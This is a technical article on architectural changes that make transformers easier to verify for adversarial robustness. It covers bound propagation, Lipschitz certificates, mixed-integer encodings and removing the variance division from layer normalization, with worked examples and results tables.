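# Architectural changes that make transformers easier to verify

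## What a verifier must bound, and how the proof method decides what to change

Robustness verification means proving that a neural network's output stays the same when its input changes slightly. Proofs are needed because of adversarial examples, which differ too little from an ordinary input for a person to notice but still change the predicted class. An attack algorithm can search for adversarial examples, but a failed search does not show that none exist, because a better algorithm may still find one. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes how defenses have repeatedly worked against the attacks of their day and then failed against stronger or merely better-tuned ones. A proof rules out adversarial examples among all inputs within a stated distance of the original.

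A transformer is a neural network that holds its input as a sequence of vectors (tokens), one for each word or image patch, and passes them through a stack of blocks with the same structure. Its characteristic operation, self-attention, replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of vectors from all the tokens. The weights in this average depend on the input, which makes proofs hard. In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) presented what they believed to be the first verification algorithm for transformers. They also deleted a division from the model's normalization layers because the proofs came out much weaker with it. Other researchers have replaced the attention scores, limited the size of the weights or exchanged softmax for a simpler function. A change that helps one kind of proof may do little for another, so anyone choosing between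 them has to start from the proof method.

### The robustness question and its measures

A classifier computes one score (a logit) for each class and predicts the class with the largest score. Write Fⱼ(x) for the score of class j on input x, and let i be the class that the model predicts for a given input x₀. For a radius r, the robustness question is whether

Fᵢ(x) − Fⱼ(x) > 0 for every class j ≠ i and every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ r.

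The distance ‖x − x₀‖ is usually Euclidean distance or the largest change in any single component. For text, Shi and colleagues measure it between word embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the model, and allow changes at one or two positions in the sentence. The proof then covers replacing one word with another only if the new word's embedding lies within the radius.

A verifier is a program that takes the model, an input x₀ and a radius r, and tries to prove that the model's prediction is the same for every input within distance r of x₀. Such a proof is called a certificate, and the certified radius is the largest r for which the verifier found one. The certified radius is a lower bound on the true safe distance, so a small value may mean that the model is fragile or only that the proof is weak. Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and provability are logically independent.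 An input's distance to a linear classifier's decision boundary has an exact formula but may be tiny, while there may be no way to prove that a network is robust even when it is hard to fool.

Two further measures describe a whole test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Verified accuracy, also called VRA, certified accuracy or certified robust accuracy, is the share that the model classifies correctly and the verifier certifies at a fixed radius. Suppose a model classifies 850 of 1,000 test images correctly and a verifier certifies 620 of those 850. Clean accuracy is 85% and verified accuracy is 62%. Certificates for any of the 150 misclassified images don't count, because a certificate proves only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the best available attack changes the prediction on 130 of the 850, accuracy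 under attack is 72%, and the true share of correct and robust predictions is between 62% and 72%. A stronger attack or a tighter proof would narrow that range.

Verified accuracies are comparable only at the same radius, in the same norm and on the same data. Some papers, including Shi et al., report the average certified radius instead. This radius is harder to compare across models for text than for images, because each text model learns its own embeddings and their scale can differ.

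### One transformer block as a sequence of operations

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes blocks that normalize after each residual addition, while many other models normalize first. A verifier must bound the same operations in either order, and the walkthrough below starts with normalization.

Layer normalization takes each token's vector, subtracts the mean of its components, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned gain and bias. Subtracting the mean is linear. The standard deviation involves squares and a square root, which are nonlinear functions of one variable. In the division, both the numerator and the denominator vary with the input.

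Three weight matrices next turn each normalized token linearly into a query, a key and a value. The attention score between two tokens is the dot product of one token's query with the other's key, scaled by a constant, so it is a sum of products in which both factors vary. An attention head (one of several attention computations that run in parallel) with 64 components per query needs 32 × 32 × 64 = 65,536 of these products for a sentence of 32 tokens.

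Softmax takes the exponential of each score in a row and divides it by the sum of the row's exponentials, which gives positive weights that sum to one. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) separates "local" activation functions, in which each output depends on a single input, from "global" ones such as softmax, in which every output depends on all inputs. For a verifier, softmax breaks down into an exponential of one variable, a linear sum, a reciprocal of one variable, and a product of two varying quantities. The weighted sum of values then multiplies each attention weight by a value vector, which takes another 65,536 products per head in the same example.

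The residual connection adds the block's input back to the attention output, which is a linear operation. The feed-forward layer usually comes with a second normalization. The layer itself consists of two linear maps with a one-variable activation function between them, such as ReLU (which sets negative numbers to zero) or the smoother GELU. The block ends with another residual addition.

The normalization, the scores, the softmax division and the weighted sum all multiply or divide two varying quantities, which an ordinary feed-forward network never does. The problem gets worse with depth because attention spreads a perturbation. If an attacker changes one word, the other words' keys and values are still constant in the first attention layer, so many of the products there are linear. From the second layer on, every token depends on the changed word.

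### Bound propagation and the planes for a product

Bound propagation computes a lower and an upper bound for every intermediate value, layer by layer. If the final lower bound on Fᵢ − Fⱼ is positive for every other class j, the verifier has a certificate. The simplest version uses intervals, whose bounds are numbers. A tighter version uses linear functions of the input as bounds, which preserve some information about how intermediate values vary together. The verifier then minimizes the final linear lower bound over the perturbation region. For a bound w·x + b and a Euclidean ball of radius r around x₀, the minimum is w·x₀ + b − r‖w‖.

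Linear bounds pass through linear maps easily. At a nonlinear operation the verifier needs a relaxation, that is, a simpler function that provably lies above or below the operation over a given range. For a convex function of one variable such as the exponential, the straight line through the two endpoints lies above the curve and any tangent lies below it. For a product xy the corresponding bounds are planes. If x lies in [a, b] and y lies in [c, d], then

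cx + ay − ac ≤ xy ≤ dx + ay − ad.

Subtracting the lower plane from xy leaves (x − a)(y − c), and subtracting xy from the upper plane leaves (x − a)(d − y). Neither difference can be negative when x and y are within their ranges, so the planes bound xy. Shi and colleagues derived these planes and proved that no other valid plane leaves a smaller total gap over the rectangle.

Take a query component q between 1 and 3 and a key component k between −1 and 2. The planes are

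−q + k + 1 ≤ qk ≤ 2q + k − 2.

At the center of the ranges, q = 2 and k = 0.5, the product is 1, and the lower and upper planes give −0.5 and 2.5. Over the whole rectangle, the planes reach −3 and 6, the same bounds that interval arithmetic gives. The planes can give tighter bounds when q and k depend on the same input. For example, let q = 2 + t and k = 0.5 + 1.5t, with t between −1 and 1. Substituting these into the lower plane gives −0.5 + 0.5t, whose minimum is −1. This is also the true minimum of the product, while interval arithmetic still gives −3.

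The choice of plane also matters. Liu and colleagues note that each of these planes has an equally valid counterpart on the other side of the surface. In this example, the counterpart of the lower plane is 2q + 3k − 6, which falls to −7 at t = −1, a far worse bound than the interval gives. With other dependences, the ranking would reverse.

The vertical gap between the two planes at the center is half the product of the two ranges' widths, here ½ × 2 × 3 = 3. Halving both ranges divides the gap by four. Wide ranges produce loose bounds, which make the ranges in the next layer wider still. The verifier may end with a negative lower bound even though no real input changes the prediction, which Liu and colleagues call a false alarm.

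Division is harder to bound than multiplication. Shi and colleagues found no convenient closed-form planes for a quotient, so they bound the reciprocal of the denominator first and then apply the planes for a product. The bound on the reciprocal is finite only if the denominator's lower bound is above zero, so for softmax they have to choose a tangent to the exponential that stays positive. If every score in a row lies between 0 and 2, the true exponentials are at least 1, but their tangent drops to about 0.027 at the left end, so the upper bound on the reciprocal of the sum can be 37 times too large. If the scores lie between 0 and 0.2, the tangent drops only to 0.995, and the bound can be too large by only about half a percent.

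They measured how fast the losses build up in small transformers trained on Yelp reviews. They perturbed one word embedding and used Euclidean distance to measure the size of the perturbation.

| Layers | Average certified radius, intervals | Average certified radius, linear bounds | Average distance to a word that changes the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
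| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

Interval bounds are useless here even for one layer. Linear bounds certify almost half of the distance in the last column with one layer and 7% of it with three. That comparison somewhat overstates how loose the bounds are, since the last column comes from a search over actual words, and a point between words might change the prediction at a shorter distance. The averages cover only ten correctly classified sentences, and the division had already been removed from the models' normalization layers. Still, the decline with depth is too steep to attribute to the small sample.

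The direction of the computation also affects how tight the bounds are. A verifier can push linear bounds forward from the input, or start from a later value and substitute the bounds of earlier layers one at a time. Working backward lets positive and negative weights cancel, which usually gives tighter bounds but takes longer. With narrower models on the same reviews, Shi and colleagues obtained an average radius of 0.599 in 12 seconds working forward throughout and 0.947 in 140 seconds working backward throughout. Their own method, which works forward through attention and backward elsewhere, reached 0.946 in 26 seconds.

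The architectural changes that make a transformer easier to certify by bound propagation are those that remove divisions, keep intermediate ranges narrow, or replace a product of two varying quantities with a function of one variable.

### A global Lipschitz bound and the margin rule

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest K such that moving the input by a distance d moves the output by at most K times d. A Lipschitz bound is any proven upper limit on this constant. Lipschitz-based verification computes one bound for the whole network in advance and then needs only the scores from a single forward pass to certify each prediction, whereas bound propagation must be rerun for every input.

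The network's bound comes from its parts. If f has constant L₁ and g has constant L₂, then applying f and then g gives

‖g(f(u)) − g(f(v))‖ ≤ L₂‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L₂L₁‖u − v‖,

so constants multiply under composition. By the triangle inequality they add when a network sums two functions. When it concatenates two outputs, as attention does with its heads, the bound is √(L₁² + L₂²). Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, used these three rules to compute bounds for whole image classifiers. In Euclidean distance, the constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the matrix's largest singular value. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, list constants for the common nonlinear functions: 1 for ReLU, about 1.13 for GELU, and ½ for softmax, for which earlier papers had used 1.

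The step from a Lipschitz bound to a certificate takes a short argument. Let a perturbation δ move the vector of scores by Δ = F(x₀ + δ) − F(x₀). The difference between the scores of classes i and j changes by Δᵢ − Δⱼ, which is the dot product of Δ with a vector that has 1 in position i, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the difference changes by at most √2‖Δ‖, and ‖Δ‖ is at most K‖δ‖. Let m be the logit margin, the gap between the largest score and the second largest. No perturbation of size r or less can change the prediction if

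m > √2 · K · r.

The certified radius is therefore m/(√2K), or any value just below it to rule out ties. The factor √2 applies to Euclidean distance. Brau and colleagues give the general version, in which the factor is 2 if distances between inputs and between scores are measured by the largest change in any component. The rule applies to the scores before any final softmax, which doesn't affect the result because it preserves their order.

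For example, a classifier with two linear layers of spectral norms 2 and 1.5 and a ReLU between them has K ≤ 2 × 1 × 1.5 = 3 by composition. If the scores for an input are 4.1, 1.4 and 0.2, the margin is 2.7. A radius of 0.5 requires a margin above √2 × 3 × 0.5 ≈ 2.12, so the rule certifies the prediction. A radius of 0.7 requires about 2.97, so the rule cannot certify the prediction at that radius. The certified radius is 2.7/(√2 × 3) ≈ 0.64. Multiplying the last layer by ten doesn't change this radius, because the margin and the bound on K both grow tenfold.

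The product of the layers' constants can far exceed the network's constant because the worst-case directions of successive layers seldom line up. For a small convolutional image classifier after ordinary training, Tsuzuku and colleagues computed a bound about 40 times the steepest slope they could find anywhere. That steepest slope was only about 1.13 times the slope near individual inputs. The search may have missed the steepest slope, so the bound may be less than 40 times too large, but most of the looseness clearly came from multiplying layer by layer, and rather little from using one constant for all inputs.

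To address this, they add √2·c·K to the scores of the wrong classes during training, where c is the radius they hope to certify. The network can then lower its loss only by raising the margin relative to K. They also note that for a very large c the best solution is a constant function, which is perfectly stable but useless as a classifier. Lipschitz-bounded models are less accurate on clean inputs for the same reason, since a function that can't change quickly has trouble separating inputs that are close together.

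Transformers pose two obstacles of their own. A residual addition has a bound of 1 + L, where L is the constant of the branch it adds, and these bounds multiply across the network. With 12 blocks and two residual additions per block, the total bound is 2²⁴, or almost 17 million, if each branch has constant 1, and 1.1²⁴, or about 10, if each has constant 0.1. The second obstacle is more basic, because one component without a finite constant makes the whole product infinite. Dot-product attention has no finite constant because, as Luo and colleagues explain, its sensitivity grows with the size of its input. Standard layer normalization has a finite constant only because implementations add a number to the variance, and the constant is large because that number is small. A designer who wants a global Lipschitz certificate must therefore give every component a small, finite constant.

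### Exact encoding as a mixed-integer program

The third method encodes the network and the perturbation region as constraints and uses an optimization solver to find the smallest value of Fᵢ − Fⱼ. If the encoding is exact and the solver finishes, the result is either a proof or a real adversarial example, so there are no false alarms. Repeating this with different radii narrows the estimate of the true safe distance.

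ReLU shows how a mixed-integer program handles a nonlinear function. Suppose v = max(0, u), where u lies between l < 0 and h > 0. The encoding introduces a variable z that must be 0 or 1 and imposes

v ≥ 0, v ≥ u, v ≤ hz, v ≤ u − l(1 − z).

If z = 1, these constraints force v = u, and if z = 0, they force v = 0. Each ReLU whose sign is undecided adds one such switch, and n switches have 2ⁿ settings. Solvers rule out most of these without trying each one, but the worst case remains intractable because complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Brau and colleagues recount. In practice, exact encoding suits small models or serves as a reference for checking looser methods.

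Any function made of finitely many linear pieces can be encoded this way. Bollig gives the example of the maximum of two numbers, which a small ReLU network computes exactly as max(u₁ − u₂, 0) + u₂. The products in attention are not piecewise linear, but they can be encoded in mixed-integer quadratic programs, which are harder to solve. A quotient w = u/v with v > 0 can also be encoded, as the quadratic equation wv = u. No finite collection of linear pieces and quadratic equations reproduces the exponential exactly, so a block with softmax has no exact encoding, even if all its other operations do.

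### Which change serves which proof

The changes a standard transformer needs thus depend on the proof method. Mean-only normalization, which subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, removes a major source of loose bounds in bound propagation. However, it is not enough for a global Lipschitz certificate, because dot-product attention still has no finite Lipschitz constant.

L2 attention computes scores as negative squared Euclidean distances between queries and keys so that attention can have a finite Lipschitz constant. It helps bound propagation less. The scores become sums of squares, which are easier to bound than products of two varying quantities, but the exponential, the softmax division and the weighted sum all remain. Cosine attention rescales queries and keys to unit length before taking dot products, which keeps the scores within fixed limits but adds another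 division.

Replacing softmax with sparsemax addresses the obstacle to exact encoding, because sparsemax is piecewise linear. Its weights, like those of softmax, are non-negative and sum to one. The scores and the weighted sum still contain products, so the resulting program is quadratic. Simpler replacements pass the scores through a ReLU or drop the nonlinearity altogether, which can also shorten the chain of relaxations in bound propagation.

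| Change to the model | What it removes from the proof | Method it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-only normalization | Division by a varying standard deviation | Bound propagation |
| L2 attention | Dot-product scores without a finite Lipschitz constant | Global Lipschitz bound |
| Cosine attention | Scores that grow with the length of queries and keys | Global Lipschitz bound |
| Limits on spectral norms and residual branches | Rapid growth of the product of constants | Global Lipschitz bound |
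| Sparsemax in place of softmax | The exponential | Exact encoding |
| ReLU or linear attention in place of softmax | The exponential and, in some versions, the division | Bound propagation and exact encoding |

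## Removing the variance division from layer normalization

Mean-only normalization changes a single operation in the transformer block. Standard layer normalization takes a token's vector x, with d components and mean μ, and computes

LN(x)ᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − μ)/σ + bᵢ, where σ = √((1/d) Σⱼ(xⱼ − μ)² + ε).

Here w and b are the learned gain and bias, and ε is a small smoothing constant, often 0.00001, that keeps σ above zero when all the components are equal. Shi and colleagues deleted σ and trained their models with

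f(x)ᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − μ) + bᵢ.

The second formula is linear in x apart from the constant b, so bounds pass through it without relaxation. The first formula needs relaxations for the square, the square root, the reciprocal and the final product. The original design applies the first formula once after the word embeddings and twice in every block.

### How the squares loosen the bounds

The verifier starts with a range for each deviation y = xᵢ − μ and needs a lower bound on σ, because dividing by a small σ gives a large output. The function y² is convex, so its tangent at any point t, the line 2ty − t², never rises above it. Since the next step takes a square root, Shi and colleagues accept only tangents that are nonnegative over the whole range of y.

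If y lies between 0.2 and 0.8, the tangent to y² at t = 0.4 stays nonnegative. It rises from 0 at the left end to 0.48 at the right end, where the true square is 0.64. If the range of y crosses zero, the tangent at t has the value −t² at y = 0, so only the flat tangent at t = 0 stays nonnegative, and the lower bound is the constant 0. That bound is exact at y = 0 and poor everywhere else. It also discards how y depends on the perturbed word, and keeping that dependence was the reason for using linear bounds instead of intervals. When a perturbation is large enough for many deviations to cross zero, the lower bound on σ falls toward √ε, and the upper bound on 1/σ rises toward 1/√ε, which is about 316 for ε = 0.00001.

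A token with four centered values, 0.5, −0.3, 0.2 and −0.4, has a mean square of 0.135, so σ is 0.37 and its reciprocal is 2.7. If each value may move by up to 0.1, the smallest possible squares are 0.16, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.075, so the reciprocal is at most 3.7. If each value may move by up to 0.3, the ranges of the second and third values include zero, so the smallest squares are 0.04, 0, 0 and 0.01, and the bound rises to 8.9. With moves of up to 0.5, all four ranges include zero and the bound is 316.

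The next table follows the first component to the end of the normalization, with a gain of 1 and a bias of 0. The third column multiplies the largest possible deviation by the largest possible reciprocal. The last column gives the largest output that any four values in these ranges can produce, given that centered values always sum to zero.

| Each value may move by | Upper bound on 1/σ | Upper bound on the first output | True maximum of the first output |
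|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 8.9 | 7.2 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 316 | 316 | 1.7 |

The bound of 316 on the reciprocal of σ is correct for these ranges, since four independent values could all be zero at once. The bound on the product is loose because the verifier combines a deviation of 1.0 with a σ near zero, even though a large deviation makes σ large. In a real model, the bound on the reciprocal is also loose, because all the deviations depend on the same perturbed word and can seldom all be zero at once.

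Even if the model keeps the variance division, a verifier can limit how loose its bounds become. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that no normalized component, before gain and bias, can exceed √(d − 1) in absolute value, where d is the number of components. The normalized components z sum to zero and their squares sum to at most d. If one component is zₖ, the other d − 1 must sum to −zₖ, so their squares sum to at least zₖ²/(d − 1). Adding zₖ² gives zₖ² · d/(d − 1) ≤ d, so zₖ² ≤ d − 1. The smoothing constant ε only shrinks the components, so the bound holds for any ε.

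For four components, the cap is 1.73, close to the true maximum in the table. For 256, the number Shi and colleagues used, the cap is about 16, while a typical normalized component has a magnitude of about 1. Clipping at the cap would therefore stop the explosion but still pass a very wide range to attention.

### The ablation on sentiment models

Shi and colleagues tested the change by varying the normalization and keeping the rest of the model fixed. They trained one-layer and two-layer transformers from scratch to classify text as positive or negative, using Yelp reviews and SST, a collection of sentences from film reviews. For each dataset and depth, they trained one model with standard normalization, one with mean-only normalization and one with no normalization. As in their comparison of depths, they measured the average certified radius for one perturbed word and the average distance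 to the nearest word that changes the prediction. All distances in the table are Euclidean, and the last column gives the certified radius divided by the distance to that nearest word.

| Data and layers | Normalization | Clean accuracy | Average certified radius | Average distance to nearest label-changing word | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | Standard | 91.7% | 0.019 | 15.4 | 0.13% |
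| Yelp, 1 | Mean-only | 91.5% | 0.483 | 1.0 | 48% |
| Yelp, 1 | None | 91.4% | 0.447 | 0.9 | 49% |
| Yelp, 2 | Standard | 92.0% | 0.002 | 15.5 | 0.016% |
| Yelp, 2 | Mean-only | 91.5% | 0.149 | 1.1 | 14% |
| Yelp, 2 | None | 91.5% | 0.154 | 1.0 | 15% |
| SST, 1 | Standard | 83.0% | 0.013 | 15.6 | 0.08% |
| SST, 1 | Mean-only | 83.2% | 0.454 | 0.66 | 69% |
| SST, 1 | None | 83.0% | 0.447 | 0.63 | 71% |
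| SST, 2 | Standard | 82.5% | 0.003 | 15.6 | 0.02% |
| SST, 2 | Mean-only | 83.5% | 0.315 | 0.63 | 50% |
| SST, 2 | None | 83.5% | 0.306 | 0.61 | 50% |

For the one-layer Yelp model, removing the division multiplies the average certified radius by 25 and lowers accuracy by 0.2 points. The factor of 25 is misleading because the two radii are measured in different embedding spaces. The standard model normalizes the embeddings first, so multiplying them all by ten, including those that encode word positions, would make σ grow tenfold and hardly change the predictions. The distances between words and the certified radius would also grow tenfold. In a mean-only model, the same rescaling can change the predictions because the first layer passes on the scale of the embeddings.

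The nearest label-changing word is 15.4 away in the standard model and 1.0 away in the mean-only model, largely because their embeddings have different scales. Comparing only this distance would therefore overstate the standard model's robustness, just as comparing only the other distance would overstate the mean-only model's. The ratio of the two distances is a better measure because it doesn't change when the embeddings are rescaled. It rises from 0.13% in the standard model to 48% in the mean-only model, a factor of about 370.

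The ratio still depends on a search over actual words, which leaves out the points between them. In the standard models, the average distance to the nearest label-changing word stays between 15.4 and 15.6 for both datasets and both depths. This suggests that the distance mainly reflects how far apart words lie in general, so the ratio may understate how tight the proofs are. An attack that searches the continuous space around each embedding would give a fairer denominator, but it is unlikely to overturn the result. For the standard model's proofs to be as tight as the mean-only model's, its predictions would have to change at an average distance of about 0.04, roughly 1/400 of the distance to the nearest label-changing word.

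The raw gain also depends on the norm. For the same pair of one-layer Yelp models, the average certified radius grows by a factor of about 80 if distance is the sum of the absolute changes, and about 9 if it is the largest single change. The ratios improve from 0.011% to 13% and from 0.17% to 27%, respectively.

Models without any normalization do about as well as mean-only models in every row. Subtracting the mean therefore doesn't measurably help the proofs, and the gain comes from removing the division. A designer could drop normalization entirely in models with one or two layers.

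Removing the variance division seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, if at all. On SST the mean-only models are more accurate by 0.2 and 1.0 points, but the test set has only 1,821 sentences, so each accuracy has a sampling error of about one point. On Yelp the mean-only models are less accurate by 0.2 and 0.5 points. The 0.5-point loss amounts to 190 of the 38,000 test reviews, which is hard to attribute to sampling error. Retraining with a different random seed might shift accuracy by a similar amount, but Shi and colleagues report only one figure per configuration.

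The standard models' certified radii were tiny partly because of the verifier used at the time. *Fast and precise certification of transformers* (2021) introduced DeepT, a verifier that tracks sets of possible values in a richer form than pairs of linear bounds, and reported average certified radii 28 times larger than the previous state of the art. Better proofs might close part of the gap without any change to the model, but a factor of 28 is well short of the full 370.

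### CenterNorm and the Lipschitz constant

Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LipsFormer*, arrived at almost the same formula while looking for a way to make vision transformers train more stably. They started from the derivative of standard layer normalization. If y is the vector of deviations, D its number of components and **1** the vector of ones, the matrix of derivatives without gain and smoothing constant is

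(1/σ) · (I − **11**ᵀ/D) · (I − yyᵀ/‖y‖²).

The two matrices in parentheses are projections, which never lengthen a vector, so the factor 1/σ sets the size of the derivative. As the components of a token become equal, σ approaches zero and the derivative grows without limit. Standard layer normalization without a smoothing constant therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant.

With a smoothing constant ε, the largest slope of layer normalization is 1/√ε, or 316 for ε = 0.00001. This is the Lipschitz constant of the whole operation, and it also limits the reciprocal of the smoothed standard deviation in bound propagation. Two such normalizations in a block multiply a layer-by-layer bound by 100,000, and 12 blocks multiply it by 10⁶⁰. No realistic logit margin is large enough to offset this, so a global Lipschitz certificate requires a different normalization or none.

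Qi and colleagues replaced layer normalization with CenterNorm:

CN(x) = γ ⊙ (D/(D − 1)) · (I − **11**ᵀ/D) x + β,

where γ is the gain, β is the bias and ⊙ multiplies component by component. The matrix subtracts the mean. It is the same operation as in the formula of Shi and colleagues, and the only difference is the factor D/(D − 1), which offsets the slight shrinkage that mean subtraction causes.

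Mean subtraction has a Lipschitz constant of 1. CenterNorm also scales the result by D/(D − 1), so with a gain of 1 its constant is D/(D − 1), or 1.004 for 256 components. Qi and colleagues round this to 1 in their later analysis, which is harmless for their purpose, but a certificate needs a true upper bound. Over 24 normalizations the factors multiply to 1.10, so rounding could overstate a certified radius by up to 10%. Shi and colleagues left out the factor, which makes the constant exactly 1.

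The learned gain γ affects the bound far more than this factor does. If the largest component of γ grows to 3 during training, the bound on the Lipschitz constant also grows to about 3. Qi and colleagues mention the option of restricting γ and β to a fixed range throughout training. Only the limit on γ affects the Lipschitz constant, since adding the same bias β to every output doesn't change the distances between them. LipShiFT, a later image classifier built for certification, also uses CenterNorm.

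Standard normalization with a gain of 1 and a bias of 0 limits the length of each token vector entering attention to √d, which is 16 for 256 components. Mean-only normalization sets no such limit, and dot-product attention becomes more sensitive as its input grows. *Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention* gives this relationship as a theoretical reason why transformers need layer normalization. If token vectors grow from block to block, mean-only normalization could make attention harder to bound than before. The ablation shows no sign of this at one or two layers.

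### Removing normalization from trained language models

The ablation covers only small models, and Shi and colleagues considered large pretrained models such as BERT too difficult to verify tightly. For larger models, evidence on how removal affects prediction quality comes from interpretability research, in which researchers try to explain a network's output by separating the contributions of its parts. Dividing by σ makes this harder because each contribution then depends on all the others. The language-model studies below did not certify any models, so they provide no evidence about the gain in provable robustness.

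All of these studies used GPT-2, a family of language models OpenAI released in 2019. The usual measure is cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the actual next token. A rise of 0.034 means that the geometric mean of this probability falls by about 3%.

Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced each token's σ with a constant, the average σ over a few sample texts. The result is mean-only normalization with the constant absorbed into the gain. Replacing σ in all layers at once broke GPT-2 small beyond repair. When Heimersheim replaced it in one layer at a time and continued training between replacements, the loss jumped at each step but recovered. The procedure took about two hours on one GPU. Vectors at the first position of a text and at end-of-text markers are much longer than the rest, so they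 needed a separate constant until near the end of the procedure.

The best model without the variance division reached a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, compared with 2.966 for a copy that kept its normalization and received the same extra training. On The Pile, a more varied text collection, the losses were 2.900 and 2.850. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, was 29.5% and 30.0%, but guessing would give 25%, so the test is barely useful for comparing the two models. Heimersheim estimated that a loss difference of 0.05 equals the effect of shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters, and did not expect developers of production models to accept that.

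Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the procedure to all four GPT-2 sizes, up to the XL model with 1.5 billion parameters. The larger models needed an additional training penalty that keeps σ similar across token positions. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, replaced the layer-by-layer schedule with a gate g that all layers share. Each layer computes

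b + g · w(x − μ)/σ + (1 − g) · c · w̃(x − μ),

where w and w̃ are separate learned gains. Training starts with g = 1, which is standard layer normalization, and lowers g gradually to 0, which is mean-only normalization. Just before g starts to fall, the method sets c to the value that best matches the two branches on average and then freezes it. The next table gives losses on OpenWebText. The column for standard normalization comes from models that Baroni and colleagues trained further without removing anything.

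| GPT-2 size | Standard normalization | Removal layer by layer | Gated removal, final normalization kept | Gated removal, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.058 | 3.069 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.755 | 2.772 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.628 | 2.623 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.514 | 2.531 |

The penalty does not clearly grow with model size. It is below 0.07 in every row, and almost zero for the large model with gated removal. Baroni and colleagues also tried longer training, but it did not close the gap. Normalization therefore seems to give a small, lasting improvement in prediction, as well as stabilizing training.

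A low average loss on familiar text can hide serious failures on other text. On The Pile, the XL model without normalization had an average loss of 130.2, against 2.44 for the original model. Its median loss was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01, so a few sequences produced the high average. When Baroni and colleagues removed sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, such as control characters, the average fell to 2.40. The failures probably occur because standard normalization scales any unusually long vector back to a normal length, while a fixed scale does not.

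This failure matters for certification because a certificate concerns the worst input in a region, which an average over test data can't reveal. But the failure is avoidable. With gated removal, the XL models had losses of 2.53 and 2.65 on the same unfiltered data.

Models without normalization also became overconfident. For GPT-2 medium, the average entropy of the predictions (how spread out the probabilities are) fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Larger logits alone do not enlarge a certified radius, because the Lipschitz bound grows along with the logit margin.

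### The final normalization

GPT-2 normalizes once more after the last block, just before it computes the scores. Kanavalau and colleagues found that without this final normalization, training can lower the loss by lengthening the last vector. Once the correct token has the highest score, multiplying all scores by a factor above 1 raises its probability, and they prove that each small training step then increases the vector's length. With the final normalization, the length doesn't affect the output, so increasing it doesn't lower the loss. When they removed the final normalization, they needed a penalty that pulls the vector's size toward a fixed target. They found it more reliable to keep the final normalization and remove only the others.

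A verifier loses little by this choice. The difference between two scores after the final normalization has the form a·(x − μ)/σ + k, where a combines the gain with the output weights and k collects the biases. Because σ is positive, this difference is positive exactly when

a·(x − μ) + kσ > 0.

If k is zero, σ drops out and the condition is linear in x. If k is not zero, the verifier has to bound σ, but not a reciprocal or a product of two varying quantities. An error in the lower bound on σ then loosens the condition by at most k times that error, whereas inside a block a poor lower bound can inflate the bound on the output a hundredfold. The divisions worth removing are therefore those inside the blocks.

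*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) considers two replacements for the final normalization. One is BandNorm, a continuous piecewise-linear function. Within one linear piece, the analysis is as simple as for mean-only normalization, but the verifier may return "unknown" if the perturbation region spans more than one piece.

The other option is to remove the final normalization completely. The score of token t is then uₜ·r + bₜ, where r is the last vector and uₜ is the token's row of output weights. Suppose each component of r may change by at most some fixed amount. The largest change that provably leaves the prediction y in place is the minimum, over all competing tokens t, of

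(score of y − score of t) / ‖u_y − uₜ‖₁,

where the denominator adds up the absolute differences between the two rows of weights. If y leads a competitor by 2 and the rows differ by 0.5, −1 and 0.5, the denominator is 2 and the radius against this competitor is 1. The formula gives the exact safe distance, with no relaxation anywhere.

The paper applies this formula to a GPT-2-scale circuit, a small set of components that accounts for one behavior, and checks a finite list of prompts one at a time. The perturbation acts on the last vector inside the network, so the certificate does not cover changes to the input words, which would have to pass through every block before reaching that vector.

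### Training without layer normalization from the start

Most of the language models above were first trained with standard normalization, which was removed later. A designer building a model for certification would prefer to train it in its final form from the start. Kanavalau and colleagues partly achieved this with eight-layer models of 1 to 30 million parameters, trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. These models began with RMSNorm, a variant that divides by the root mean square of the components without subtracting the mean, and the gate removed it during training. Averaged over six random seeds, the final loss was 0.7% to 1.5% higher than with normalization when the last normalization layer was kept, and 0.8% to 1.8% higher when that layer was also removed. The second range excludes one failed run. The researchers do not claim that the same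 schedule would work for models with billions of parameters.

Training with no normalization at any point has worked for small models, including the one-layer and two-layer classifiers in the ablation. Baroni and colleagues cite earlier toy language models that also trained this way, but expect the approach to fail for larger ones. Depth alone need not prevent it, since Qi and colleagues recount that the ReZero method trained 120-layer transformers by multiplying each residual branch by a learned factor that starts at zero. Small factors on the branches also slow the growth of the Lipschitz bound, so they help with certification as well as training stability.

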